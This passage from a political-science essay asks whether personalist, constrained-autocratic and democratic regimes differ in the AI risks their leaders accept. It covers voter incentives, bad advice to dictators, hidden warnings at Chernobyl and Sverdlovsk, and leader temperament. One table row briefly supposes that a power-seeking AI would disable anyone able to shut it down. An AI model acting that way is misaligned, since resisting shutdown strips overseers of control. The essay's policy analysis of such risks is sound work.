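Its theory still complicates Weeks's distinction, because an elite that is able to remove the leader may not want to do so over the deaths of strangers. Officials who would turn on a leader for losing a war, which threatens the regime and their own positions, might forgive an AI accident that hurt only ordinary citizens. Constrained autocracies could then behave more like personalist regimes than like democracies. As an example, Quiroz Flores and Smith say China's government made a serious effort after the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, where it feared protest, but gave only half-hearted help after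 the 2010 earthquake in remote Qinghai.

Later work by Smirnov and colleagues supports part of this picture. They used weather records from 1950 to 2010 instead of reported disasters, because the quality of reporting may depend on a country's wealth and type of government. They found that floods made leaders more likely to leave office by regular means, such as elections or term limits, and that democracies withstood the pressure better than other regimes. The effect of drought was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also suggest that an autocratic elite might act after all, because replacing the leader by the usual procedure can relieve public anger and save the regime.

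Neither floods nor droughts significantly affected coups and other irregular exits. Smirnov and colleagues cite research by Goemans showing that 80% of leaders who lose power irregularly suffer punishments ranging from exile to execution. If unintended disasters seldom lead to such exits, the argument that dictators have more to fear from failure than elected leaders is weaker for these disasters than for war.

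Ahlerup likewise found that disasters raised leadership turnover except in highly democratic countries. But he counted disasters, and Smirnov and colleagues measured rainfall, so neither study tests whether democratic leaders lose their jobs because of deaths.

### Voters reward relief more than prevention

American voters seem to give leaders little encouragement to invest in preventing disaster deaths, even though a leader who could lose office over a high death toll ought to do so. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) compared federal disaster spending in some 3,100 counties with the vote for the president's party in five elections from 1988 to 2004. The study used fixed effects for counties and years, so the results come from changes in spending within the same county.

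Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. In a separate calculation, Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% rise in total relief spending, about $122 million, would win about 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, yet each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

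Healy and Malhotra tried to find out why. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes, which suggests the problem isn't that voters can't tell which president deserves the credit for, say, a flood barrier. Especially large projects won no votes either. The best-supported explanation was that voters reward money they receive personally. Relief payments to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Funding AI safety research would also serve a shared purpose rather than pay individual voters. Malhotra later applied the finding to pandemics in Good Authority, arguing that politicians gain little or nothing from preparing for one.

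The main challenge comes from *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024). They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the opposite. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

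Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters like prevention but rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows an event already in the news. Politicians may also misjudge voters. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

Both findings can be true. The survey told respondents what each governor had spent, which few voters know in a real election, and their hypothetical votes had no consequences. Better evidence comes from 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. The sample is small, but the result counts against the idea that voters dislike paying for prevention.

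But publicity might not be enough. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a formal model in which politicians know their own motives and voters don't. Fully rational voters in this model are certain that the government underspends on prevention, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more. Gilens and colleagues place the model among explanations that rely on mistrust of how governments spend prevention money. Their respondents generally did not find the risk of misspent funds a compelling reason to prefer relief to prevention.

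Elections can therefore hold leaders to account and still do little to prevent an AI accident. A prime minister who delays a profitable system for another year of tests may never be able to show what the delay prevented. If she allows the system and it fails, she can shut it down the next morning, compensate the victims and summon the company's executives, and voters will see her do it. A leader who expects to be judged on that response has a reason to plan it carefully but still accept the risk of an accident.

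### Limited accidents and national disasters

How much more democratic leaders have to fear than dictators depends on the size of the harm. After a limited accident, company executives, engineers and regulators will usually take the blame, so democratic leaders have nearly as little to fear as dictators. The difference could return if a leader had personally championed the system, or if journalists found a warning with the leader's name on it.

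A national disaster might kill thousands of people in one country or stop its payment system for weeks. A government can't easily hide harm on this scale, and the survivors will want someone held responsible. The difference between democracies and personalist regimes should therefore persist, though it should be weaker than in war if the leader can plausibly blame a company or a foreign power.

Autocracies whose elite can remove the leader are harder to classify, because it matters whom an accident hurts as well as how many. Officials may disregard the deaths of poor villagers, but an AI failure that emptied the officials' bank accounts or disabled the army's networks would hurt the people the leader depends on.

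Even in a democracy, the threat of punishment by voters may be too remote to change much. Natural disasters that kill 10,000 people occur at a rate of 0.21% a year in democracies, so a leader serving a four-year term has less than a 1% chance of facing them. The rate is low partly because democracies prepare better, and AI could prove more dangerous than natural disasters. But a leader who thinks a national AI disaster is equally unlikely during his term won't worry much about how voters would react to it.

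### Global catastrophes and leaders who expect to survive

If an AI catastrophe kills everyone, nobody is left to punish a leader, so this source of the difference between regimes disappears and only the prospect of his own death can restrain him. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of angry survivors, but their governments might have suspended elections and taken emergency powers, making leaders harder to punish.

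One objection is that a leader may expect to survive a disaster that kills other people. Governments have planned for this. During the Cold War, the United States kept a secret bunker for Congress beneath a hotel in West Virginia. During the Covid pandemic, people who wanted to meet President Putin often had to quarantine for two weeks first, whereas Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, ended up in intensive care. Two cases don't establish a general difference between regimes, but a ruler who doesn't have to campaign or face a parliament can isolate himself more easily.

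Rulers do seem to invest more in safety when they and their supporters are exposed to the danger. Quiroz Flores (2015) counted sea-level stations as a minimum measure of protection against disasters from the ocean. Leaders with large coalitions installed more of them, but leaders in all political systems installed more when the capital was close to the coast, where the sea threatened members of their own coalition.

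This is encouraging for dangers that nobody can avoid, since even autocrats took precautions when their own circle was at risk. But it also suggests that they would take fewer if they could move that circle out of danger. A bunker can hold a dictator's few hundred essential supporters but not an electorate. After a catastrophe that most people survived, a sheltered dictator could therefore emerge with his coalition intact, while a sheltered prime minister would still have to face the voters. The difference from democracies would then return for any autocracy that could protect its elite.

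How plausible this is depends on the danger:

| Danger | Would shelter or distance save the leader? |
|---|---|
| An AI accident confined to another region | Yes, distance may be enough |
| Long failure of power, payments or supplies | Probably for some months, but he has to keep feeding and paying his soldiers |
| A pandemic from a pathogen that AI helped to design | Possibly, if he learns of it in time and can stay isolated until there is a vaccine |
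| Nuclear war after an AI error | He might survive the first weeks in a bunker, and then rule a ruined country |
| Loss of control to an AI system that seeks power | Very unlikely, because the system would have reason to disable anyone able to shut it down |

A leader may wrongly believe that a shelter would protect him, and his decision depends on what he believes. But losing control of AI should worry him even if he expects to survive, because he would no longer be in charge.

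## Testing whether warnings reach the leader

The prospect of losing control of AI can restrain a leader only if he knows about it. In war, a personalist leader might attack because frightened officials have told him that he will win. Officials could also hide the risks of AI from him. If personalist leaders' officials hid more than constrained leaders' officials did, personalist leaders would take more risk, even if no leader expected punishment for an accident.

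### Why officials hide bad news

An official who owes his job to one man may lose it by bringing him bad news. Even a correct warning gains the official little, because if it prevents a disaster, nobody can show that the disaster would have happened. Erica Frantz and Natasha Ezrow, political scientists who studied dictatorships' foreign policy mistakes, called such officials "yes men". They argued that personalist leaders have more of them because these leaders appoint and dismiss the people around them at will. Members of a politburo or a junta have some power of their own, so they can disagree more safely.

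The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the ruler's side of this problem in 1998 as the dictator's dilemma. A ruler who punishes dissent can't tell whether people agree with him or are afraid of him. Suppose a leader thinks a project has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and he asks an expert who knows whether it is. The expert always approves a safe project. If the expert can speak freely, he approves a dangerous one only 10% of the time, so his approval should lower the leader's estimate to 9%. If the expert is frightened, he approves a dangerous one 90% of the time, so his approval should lower the estimate only to 47%.

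The dilemma makes a leader more willing to take risks only if he believes the flattery. A dictator who understood why everyone praised his plans would ignore the praise and still think the plans might well be dangerous. Saddam Hussein apparently believed the praise he received. *War is Bad Advice* (Radtke 2014), a presentation of doctoral research, cites recordings of meetings in which Saddam was almost certain that Iraq would beat the United States and most of his senior commanders kept agreeing with him.

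Radtke also offers a model of why a ruler would choose such advisers. Competent advisers make his power more valuable, but they are also better at overthrowing him. Let s be the leader's share of power, which is more than half in a personalist regime. A competent adviser raises the value of that power by a proportion Δ and a crony lowers it by the same proportion. Let θ be the chance that a competent adviser's coup would succeed. As long as nobody attempts a coup, the leader's payoffs are

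competent adviser: s(1 + Δ) − θ/(1 − s)

crony: s(1 − Δ)

The term θ/(1 − s) represents the leader's fear, which Radtke assumes grows as he leaves less power to others. The leader does better with the competent adviser only if

θ < 2Δ·s·(1 − s)

If Δ is 0.25, a leader with 60% of the power will accept a competent adviser only if the adviser's coup would have at most a 12% chance of success. With 90% of the power, the limit is 4.5%, and it approaches zero as his share approaches 100%.

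To test the idea, Radtke collected data on 2,052 defence ministers who served between 1945 and 2000. He counted ministers as cronies if, for example, they were old friends of the leader or had almost no relevant experience, and as purged if they were later imprisoned or killed. Countries with cronies or purged ministers started more militarized disputes. Once Radtke included both in his statistical model, the coefficient for personalist rule fell from 0.14 to 0.01, leaving almost no association between personalist rule and starting disputes. Cronies made more difference in countries that were weaker than their opponents, where a realistic adviser would have had most reason to object.

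These results are preliminary, and they don't isolate the effect of bad advice. A leader who can make a friend defence minister, or have a minister shot, is usually one nobody can punish. The friend is also unlikely to overthrow him after a defeat. Radtke's measure of cronyism may therefore reflect the leader's safety from punishment as well as poor information.

### Why bad advice may matter more for AI

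A leader planning an invasion can check his generals' reports against satellite photographs and foreign newspapers. With AI he depends much more on specialists, who disagree. Those who know most about a system have often built it and want to continue. A leader can therefore get a falsely reassuring answer even if nobody lies to him.

But some warnings about AI are easier to get than military intelligence. The general case for worrying is public, and any dictator can have the international safety report translated. He can't learn from foreign publications that his own laboratory's newest system failed a test last week. That news has to pass from an engineer to a director and then to a minister, any of whom may soften it. If four people in turn each pass on a warning with a probability of 0.8, it reaches the leader 41% of the time. If fear lowers the probability to 0.5, it reaches him 6% of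 the time. Softening matters too, since understating the danger by a factor of about 2.4 could reproduce the difference between regimes in the earlier war example.

Elected leaders depend on such chains too. Where private companies develop AI, warnings pass through executives who have a product to release, and employees may worry about their jobs or shares. Three secret state programmes show in more detail where warnings get lost.

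### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. It had two dangerous features. First, when more of the water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up and produce still more steam. Second, each control rod, which operators lowered into the core to slow or stop the reaction, had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there briefly grew stronger. With the equivalent of only seven rods left in the core, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

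*The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), better known as INSAG-7, gives the fullest account of who knew about these defects. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote it, and it includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission that had examined the design documents.

The first serious warning came in November 1975, when an accident at the Leningrad plant, the first with RBMK reactors, released radioactivity. The ministry responsible for the reactor's design set up a commission, whose members understood that the reactor's own characteristics had caused the accident. The commission recommended further calculations and noted a proposal for a faster shutdown system. But the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, and nobody told the people in charge of running RBMK plants what had really happened.

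The authorities did tighten the operating rules after the Leningrad accident. According to Nuclear Engineering International, operators now had to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below the equivalent of 15 rods. Staff at Chernobyl thought this rule was meant to keep power evenly distributed across the core. They didn't know that the emergency shutdown might fail, or make things worse, if they broke it.

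The second warning came in late 1983, when engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl measured the effect of the graphite. One of those reactors was Chernobyl's Unit 4, which exploded less than three years later. In December the Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific supervisor, warned that the effect was dangerous and that more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the chief designer's organisation wrote to all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit how many rods operators could raise completely, but it never imposed the limit. The IAEA's advisers found that many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur, and that the matter was then forgotten.

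Secrecy explains the failure after Leningrad better than the failure after Ignalina, because the plants received a letter about the rods in 1984 but nobody acted on it.

On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could power the plant's pumps as it slowed down. They had raised nearly all the control rods, more than the limit allowed. An engineer pressed the emergency button, for reasons investigators never established, and the power surged. The IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably a decisive factor.

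At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts attributed the accident mainly to an extremely improbable combination of violations by the staff. *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported analysts' view that the Soviet authorities also recognised the effect of steam as a contributing cause. The experts didn't mention the problem with the rods, which they first acknowledged in 1987. That year a court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in labour camps, but no designer of the reactor stood trial.

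Some of the alleged violations broke no rule. For example, no rule before the accident prohibited the staff from running the reactor below 700 megawatts of thermal power. In 1992 the IAEA's advisers gave less weight to the operators' mistakes but still faulted them for improvising changes to the test when the reactor was in an unexpected condition.

The record is clearer about what the operators didn't know than what the Politburo didn't know. In July 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev complained to colleagues that experts had assured them for decades that the reactors were safe. This fits the mechanism, although any leader has reason to say so after a disaster. The designers may also have misled themselves. The Soviet commission thought the designers knew about the defects but never calculated how bad the consequences could be, so nobody had a realistic estimate to send upwards. There was no independent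 regulator to make one either. Until 1984 the body that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Officials said the victims had eaten or handled contaminated meat. Two Soviet physicians presented this account in the United States in 1988, describing 96 cases and 64 deaths. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues who heard them thought the explanation plausible but wanted more evidence.

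Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues were able to investigate the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) describes how they reconstructed the epidemic from a list of 68 dead people that the Russian government had used to compensate families, interviews with relatives, gravestones, and notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies.

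The researchers worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility. Five of those sixty lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip that began on Monday 2 April. From then until the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. Livestock had died in six villages farther out on the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away. A cloud of spores from the compound would have produced this pattern, and contaminated meat would not.

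The official story misdirected part of the response. Newspapers and posters warned people about uninspected meat, and officials burned meat confiscated at checkpoints. Medical teams still gave out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people.

Sverdlovsk is weaker evidence than Chernobyl about what leaders hear. It shows officials deceiving doctors, residents and foreign governments, but a government that lies to the public may still know the truth. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting to an illegal programme would have been embarrassing. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief official in the region during the outbreak, reportedly said the KGB had admitted that military work caused it. That doesn't tell us what Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader in 1979, knew. The case fits better with the earlier argument about attribution,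 because the lie protected officials from blame whether or not Brezhnev had been misled.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers relied on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and assumed lithium-7 would contribute very little. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, which released more tritium and more neutrons.

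Fallout landed on inhabited atolls to the east. The American navy evacuated more than 230 islanders two to three days later, and many of those from Rongelap, the worst affected atoll, developed burns and lost hair. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

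The mechanism described by Wintrobe and by Frantz and Ezrow applies only when someone knows the true danger. The designers had not foreseen the effect of lithium-7, so nobody was hiding it. A president who encouraged his scientists to speak freely would still have received the wrong figure. The physicists who had studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere were more careful in one respect, because they assumed exaggerated values for reactions they hadn't measured.

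The commanders did receive a different warning. At a briefing around midnight, forecasters told them that the winds had become less favourable, but the commanders went ahead. The islanders suffered partly because of an error nobody had noticed and partly because officials had accepted a risk.

The American government then played down the harm. Its Atomic Energy Commission announced that the islanders had no burns and were well, and the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, suggested that the fishing boat must have been inside the danger zone. By then the crew had reached home and Japanese newspapers had reported their story.

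### Secrecy or regime type

None of these three programmes belonged to a personalist regime. The United States was a democracy, and Brezhnev and Gorbachev led a party whose senior members had removed Khrushchev and could remove them too. The cases show that people may not receive important warnings even in constrained regimes, but they can't show that personalist leaders hear less than other leaders.

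Secrecy explains much of this, even without a frightening dictator. Officials who handle secrets tell people only what they need for their own jobs, and someone has to decide in advance what each person needs to know. Knowing about the Leningrad accident would have helped every RBMK operator, but the people who understood it worked for a ministry that also built nuclear weapons. American officials had been similarly secretive with the physicists at Oak Ridge.

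A warning can fail to reach the leader even without secrecy. Three months before Chernobyl, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after a launch in cold weather. Engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had advised against launching, but their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection. NASA was a civilian agency in a democracy, and its engineers risked their careers at most, yet an ordinary hierarchy with a schedule to keep was enough to stop the warning.

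Regime type made a larger difference after the accidents. A presidential commission published the history of the *Challenger* decision within five months. The Moscow Times reported in *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* that Soviet and Russian officials had spent ten years defending natural explanations for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Because the false account of the Leningrad accident survived, Chernobyl's operators still did not know what had happened there more than a decade later. A democracy's faster correction could prevent a second accident, though it may not save the victims of the first.

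This advantage is smaller when a democracy's own programme is secret. After Castle Bravo, the Japanese press exposed the harm to the fishermen. Swedish instruments detected the fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident. Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* traces the first report with the correct place and time to a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt, which printed it nine months after the outbreak. An AI accident that spread to foreign computers would also be hard to hide. A dangerous failure inside a closed laboratory would be much easier to hide, though it could be just as useful a warning.

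A secret government project in the United States might therefore pass on warnings less reliably than an open research programme in an autocracy. If both countries ran secret projects, the democracy would probably have some advantage, because its courts, legislators and journalists may eventually force information out. Personalist rule adds fear of the leader to whatever secrecy already exists, but the evidence for this comes from war, in cases such as Saddam's Iraq and in Radtke's preliminary statistics.

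### Whether Chinese censorship makes an AI catastrophe likelier

Bill Drexel and his co-authors make the best-known argument that regime type matters for AI accidents. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Drexel and Kelley, 2023) argues that the danger of such accidents is most severe in China. *Catalyzing Crisis* (Drexel and Withers, 2024), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, repeats the claim, citing China's push to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of accidents.

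Drexel and Kelley describe two ways censorship could increase the danger. First, when the government hides accidents or falsifies death tolls, citizens can't demand reform and companies face little pressure to be careful. They call the result "disaster amnesia" and think it helps explain why Chinese people are so optimistic about technology. In an Ipsos survey published in 2022, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

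The second way is closer to the dictator's dilemma. Local officials protect their careers by hiding trouble from their superiors, so small problems grow. In the 1990s, at least a million people in China caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while officials suppressed early reports. Many of those officials were later promoted. Drexel and Kelley also cite the concealment of the SARS outbreak for about four months. Their other example is Wuhan, where weeks passed before the government acknowledged that the new coronavirus spread between people, and seven million people had left the city by then.

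These examples are good evidence that Chinese officials hide emergencies. They are weaker evidence that an AI catastrophe is more likely to start in China than elsewhere, because Drexel and Kelley selected disasters that happened and didn't compare accident rates across regimes. Democracies have also had industrial disasters, including the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. A fair test would compare countries with similar technology and wealth.

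One of Drexel and Kelley's own examples suggests that censorship doesn't always prevent learning. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, officials buried some of the wreckage, and Drexel and Kelley think the reforms that followed did little for public safety. But the government also slowed its fastest trains, and China's high-speed railways have had very few passenger deaths since. Engineers can learn from an accident that newspapers aren't allowed to discuss, as long as someone tells them about it, but the Soviet authorities failed to tell engineers about the accident at Leningrad.

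The survey is also hard to interpret. Ipsos asked its questions before the release of ChatGPT, and people whose country has grown rich quickly have other reasons to like new technology. Respondents in a censored country may give the answer that seems safe, so pollsters face Wintrobe's dilemma as dictators do.

Drexel and Kelley anticipate two objections. The first is that China regulates AI more readily than the United States. They reply that many of China's rules exist to protect the government and control information. The second is that American companies build the most advanced systems. They reply that people can steal or copy a model and remove its safety features, but they accept that the United States runs a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in developing new capabilities. A country with a worse safety culture can still be less likely to cause the first catastrophe if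 others reach the most dangerous systems before it does.

The argument doesn't depend on personalist rule, either, because the HIV scandal and SARS happened when China's civilian elite could remove the leader. Drexel and Kelley add that the media have become far more restricted under Xi Jinping. If officials have also become more afraid of Xi, the older cases may understate the problem, but we can't tell from them by how much.

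### Chinese experts who do warn

Chinese scientists have been able to discuss catastrophic AI risk openly. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces such concerns to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In February 2025, members of this wider community launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they present as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize; Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

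These people can bring a general warning close to China's top leadership. Singer and colleagues think they may have influenced a speech by Xi. This counts against a simple version of Drexel's argument, in which censorship would leave Chinese leaders unaware that AI could be catastrophic.

The association is less useful for finding out whether a particular Chinese system is dangerous. As of mid-2025 its main function was to represent China abroad, and unlike the British and American institutes, it didn't test advanced models itself. Some of its member organisations do test them, for example by checking whether a model will help users make dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. They also suspect that the government backs the association mostly because it wants a place in international discussions, and that the government's immediate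 priority is economic growth.

Talking about the dangers of AI in general is also safer than reporting that a project the leader has praised is failing. An adviser may give general warnings for years without ever having to report such a failure. The existence of these experts therefore shows that Chinese leaders can hear about the risk, but it is little evidence of whether an urgent and unwelcome warning about one of their own systems would reach them.

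### Hearing a warning and not believing it

Better reporting can help a leader who hasn't received a warning, but more reports of the same kind may not persuade one who has received it and thinks it is wrong. This difference matters for comparing regimes, because free speech is a much better remedy for the first problem than for the second.

| What goes wrong | Example | Would free speech help? |
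|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows about the danger | Lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo test | Only if it leads more people to check the calculations |
| Someone knows but doesn't tell the people who need to know | The real cause of the Leningrad accident | Yes, in most cases |
| People hear the warning but don't believe it or take it seriously | The 1984 letter about the RBMK control rods | Somewhat, since critics can repeat the warning, but optimists can answer it |
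| The leader believes the warning and goes ahead | Kennedy's blockade of Cuba | Not through better information, though it may help others to stop him |

In a personalist regime, a leader who rejects warnings can stop receiving them. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao Zedong criticising the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to speed up farming and industry. Mao treated the letter as an attack and dismissed him. Other officials learned what happened to critics, and many went on reporting imaginary harvests during a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people. An elected leader can ignore an expert too, but the expert can usually publish, testify to the legislature or advise the opposition.

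People in open societies also disbelieve warnings that turn out to be right. In 1980 the American government accused the Soviet Union of causing the Sverdlovsk epidemic. According to the National Security Archive, Meselson doubted the accusation because most of the intelligence came second-hand from Soviet doctors. His doubts grew when an American professor who had been living in the city said he noticed nothing unusual. Meselson was free to question everyone involved, and his scepticism was reasonable given the evidence he had. He changed his mind after he was able to investigate in the city, thirteen years after the outbreak.

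Whether leaders believe a warning depends partly on who gives it. A government may distrust what a rival says about the safety of its AI systems, just as Meselson was reluctant to rely on American intelligence about a Soviet laboratory. Politicians can be equally suspicious of warnings from domestic AI companies, which may want attention, or rules that burden their competitors.

A leader who thinks this way has the dictator's dilemma in reverse. His experts may be completely honest and free to speak, but he learns almost nothing from their warnings because he thinks they would probably warn him even if the system were safe. Suppose he again starts with an even chance that a system is dangerous. He assumes that experts always warn him about a dangerous system but also warn him about a safe one 90% of the time. A warning should raise his estimate only from 50% to 53%.

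## Testing temperament against fear of a rival

A leader may believe a warning about AI and still go ahead, either because he likes taking risks or because he fears what a rival will do if he holds back. If the rival slows down, a leader who likes risk will probably keep taking risks, while a frightened one should slow down too, as long as he can see that the rival has.

Weeks claims that personalist politics brings men who like using force to the top, so temperament could make personalist regimes more dangerous than others. Fear of a rival gives no reason to expect this difference, because a rival can frighten an elected leader as easily as a dictator.

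### What leaders did before they took office

In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2012) looked for signs of temperament in leaders' life histories. They collected the military backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. Using dispute data through 2001, they tested whether leaders with particular backgrounds initiated more militarized disputes.

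Scholars had long disagreed about how military service affects attitudes to force. Some thought it teaches people to see force as a solution, while others thought officers are cautious because they know the harm war does. Horowitz and Stam suspected that the answer depends on whether the soldier has fought, because someone who served without seeing combat, like Kaiser Wilhelm II, is comfortable with force but has never faced its dangers. They also looked at former rebels. Most rebellions fail, and rebels who lose often end up in prison or dead, so a rebel who goes on to lead a country is probably unusually willing to take risks.

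The table gives the yearly chance that a leader initiates a dispute, as their statistical model predicts it.

| Leader's background | Chance of initiating a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| Former rebel with military service but no combat | 24% |

In relative terms, military service without combat raised the chance by 55%, and a rebel past by 58%. Service without combat also made leaders more likely to start wars. A rebel past alone had no statistically significant effect on starting wars, though leaders who had won their rebellions started significantly more of them.

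Horowitz and Stam's result for former rebels held when they controlled simultaneously for recent civil wars, revolutionary leaders and leaders who had seized power irregularly, for example in a coup. They added these controls because former rebels might come to power in troubled times, when disputes are likely whoever is in charge.

These findings are only partly about a taste for risk. Horowitz and Stam attribute the result for leaders who served without seeing combat to their not knowing how bad war is. Such leaders may underestimate the harm war does without enjoying danger. Victorious rebels may have learned that force works, but we can infer little from that belief about how they would treat a reactor or an AI system. A rebel's original decision to take up arms is better evidence of temperament, because he made it knowing that he would probably lose.

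### Whether personalist regimes select such leaders

The effect of a leader's military background depended on regime type. In extreme autocracies, military service without combat raised the yearly chance of initiating a dispute by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 1 point elsewhere. Combat experience raised it by about 8 points in extreme autocracies and had no clear effect elsewhere. A rebel past had about the same effect in both groups of countries. Extreme autocracies whose leaders had none of these backgrounds were no more likely than other countries to start disputes.

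Horowitz and Stam explain the result for combat veterans partly by selection. In a democracy, voters and parties can reject the most aggressive generals. After the Second World War, Americans elected Dwight Eisenhower rather than the more belligerent Douglas MacArthur. Where men come to power through coups, the aggressive ones have an advantage. This explanation is close to Weeks's claim, but the numbers would look the same if aggressive men reached power everywhere and only autocracies failed to restrain them in office.

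Horowitz and Stam call a country an extreme autocracy if it scores −7 or lower on a common scale from −10 to 10. Some of these autocracies have a civilian elite that can remove the leader, so the comparison also isn't between personalist and constrained regimes.

In a 2015 article, *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, Jeff Colgan and Jessica Weeks argue that revolutions tend to bring ambitious, risk-tolerant people to power, and that personalist regimes then leave them unrestrained. Revolutionary governments were most likely to start disputes when they were also personalist. If they are right, a leader's temperament and his ability to escape punishment reinforce each other, and we should worry less about a personalist ruler who inherited power from his father than about one who fought for it.

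### Whether a taste for force extends to technology

A ruler who enjoys using force may not be as willing to accept the risks of a dangerous machine. Horowitz and Stam mention a survey of retired American officers in which those who had seen combat were less sensitive to risk than the others but favored stricter limits on when to use force. The same person can therefore be willing to take risks and reluctant to fight.

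Psychologists have studied whether people who take one kind of risk also take others. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked American students how likely they were to do risky things in five areas: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The activities included bungee jumping, cheating on an exam and co-signing a friend's car loan. Students who took risks in one area were often cautious in another, so it made little sense to call someone risk-seeking in general.

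Weber and colleagues separate two reasons why someone might take a risk:

preference = a·(expected benefit) + b·(perceived risk) + c

Here a is the weight a person gives to benefits, b is his attitude to the danger he perceives, and c is a constant. The value of b is negative if he dislikes danger and positive if he is attracted to it. Suppose a is 1, b is −1 and c is 0, and a project offers a benefit of 6. If he puts the risk at 8, his preference is −2 and he stays away. If he puts it at 4, his preference is +2 and he goes ahead, although he dislikes danger just as much. Weber and colleagues found that differences in risk-taking between areas of life came mostly from how people perceived risks and benefits, not from b.

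Research found that entrepreneurs, despite their reputation for loving risk, differ from other managers mainly in being too optimistic about their chances. Once researchers allow for that optimism, entrepreneurs prefer moderate risks, as other managers do. Founders of AI companies are entrepreneurs too, so they may be willing to build dangerous systems because they think the danger is smaller than others do.

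More recent research makes it harder to reject the idea of a general taste for risk. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues gave people 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires, reports of actual behaviour and games played for money. The measures tended to agree very little with one another. On a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* reports average correlations of 0.08 to 0.20 within each of the three kinds of measure, and 0.03 to 0.13 across them.

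Frey and colleagues nevertheless found a common factor behind the measures, much as psychologists find general intelligence behind different mental tests. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this factor accounted for 61% of the variance their model explained. Seven narrower factors, such as health, traffic and financial risk, accounted for the rest. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* describes the split more loosely, as half and half. The general factor was also stable, with a reliability of 0.85 when the researchers retested 109 people after six months.

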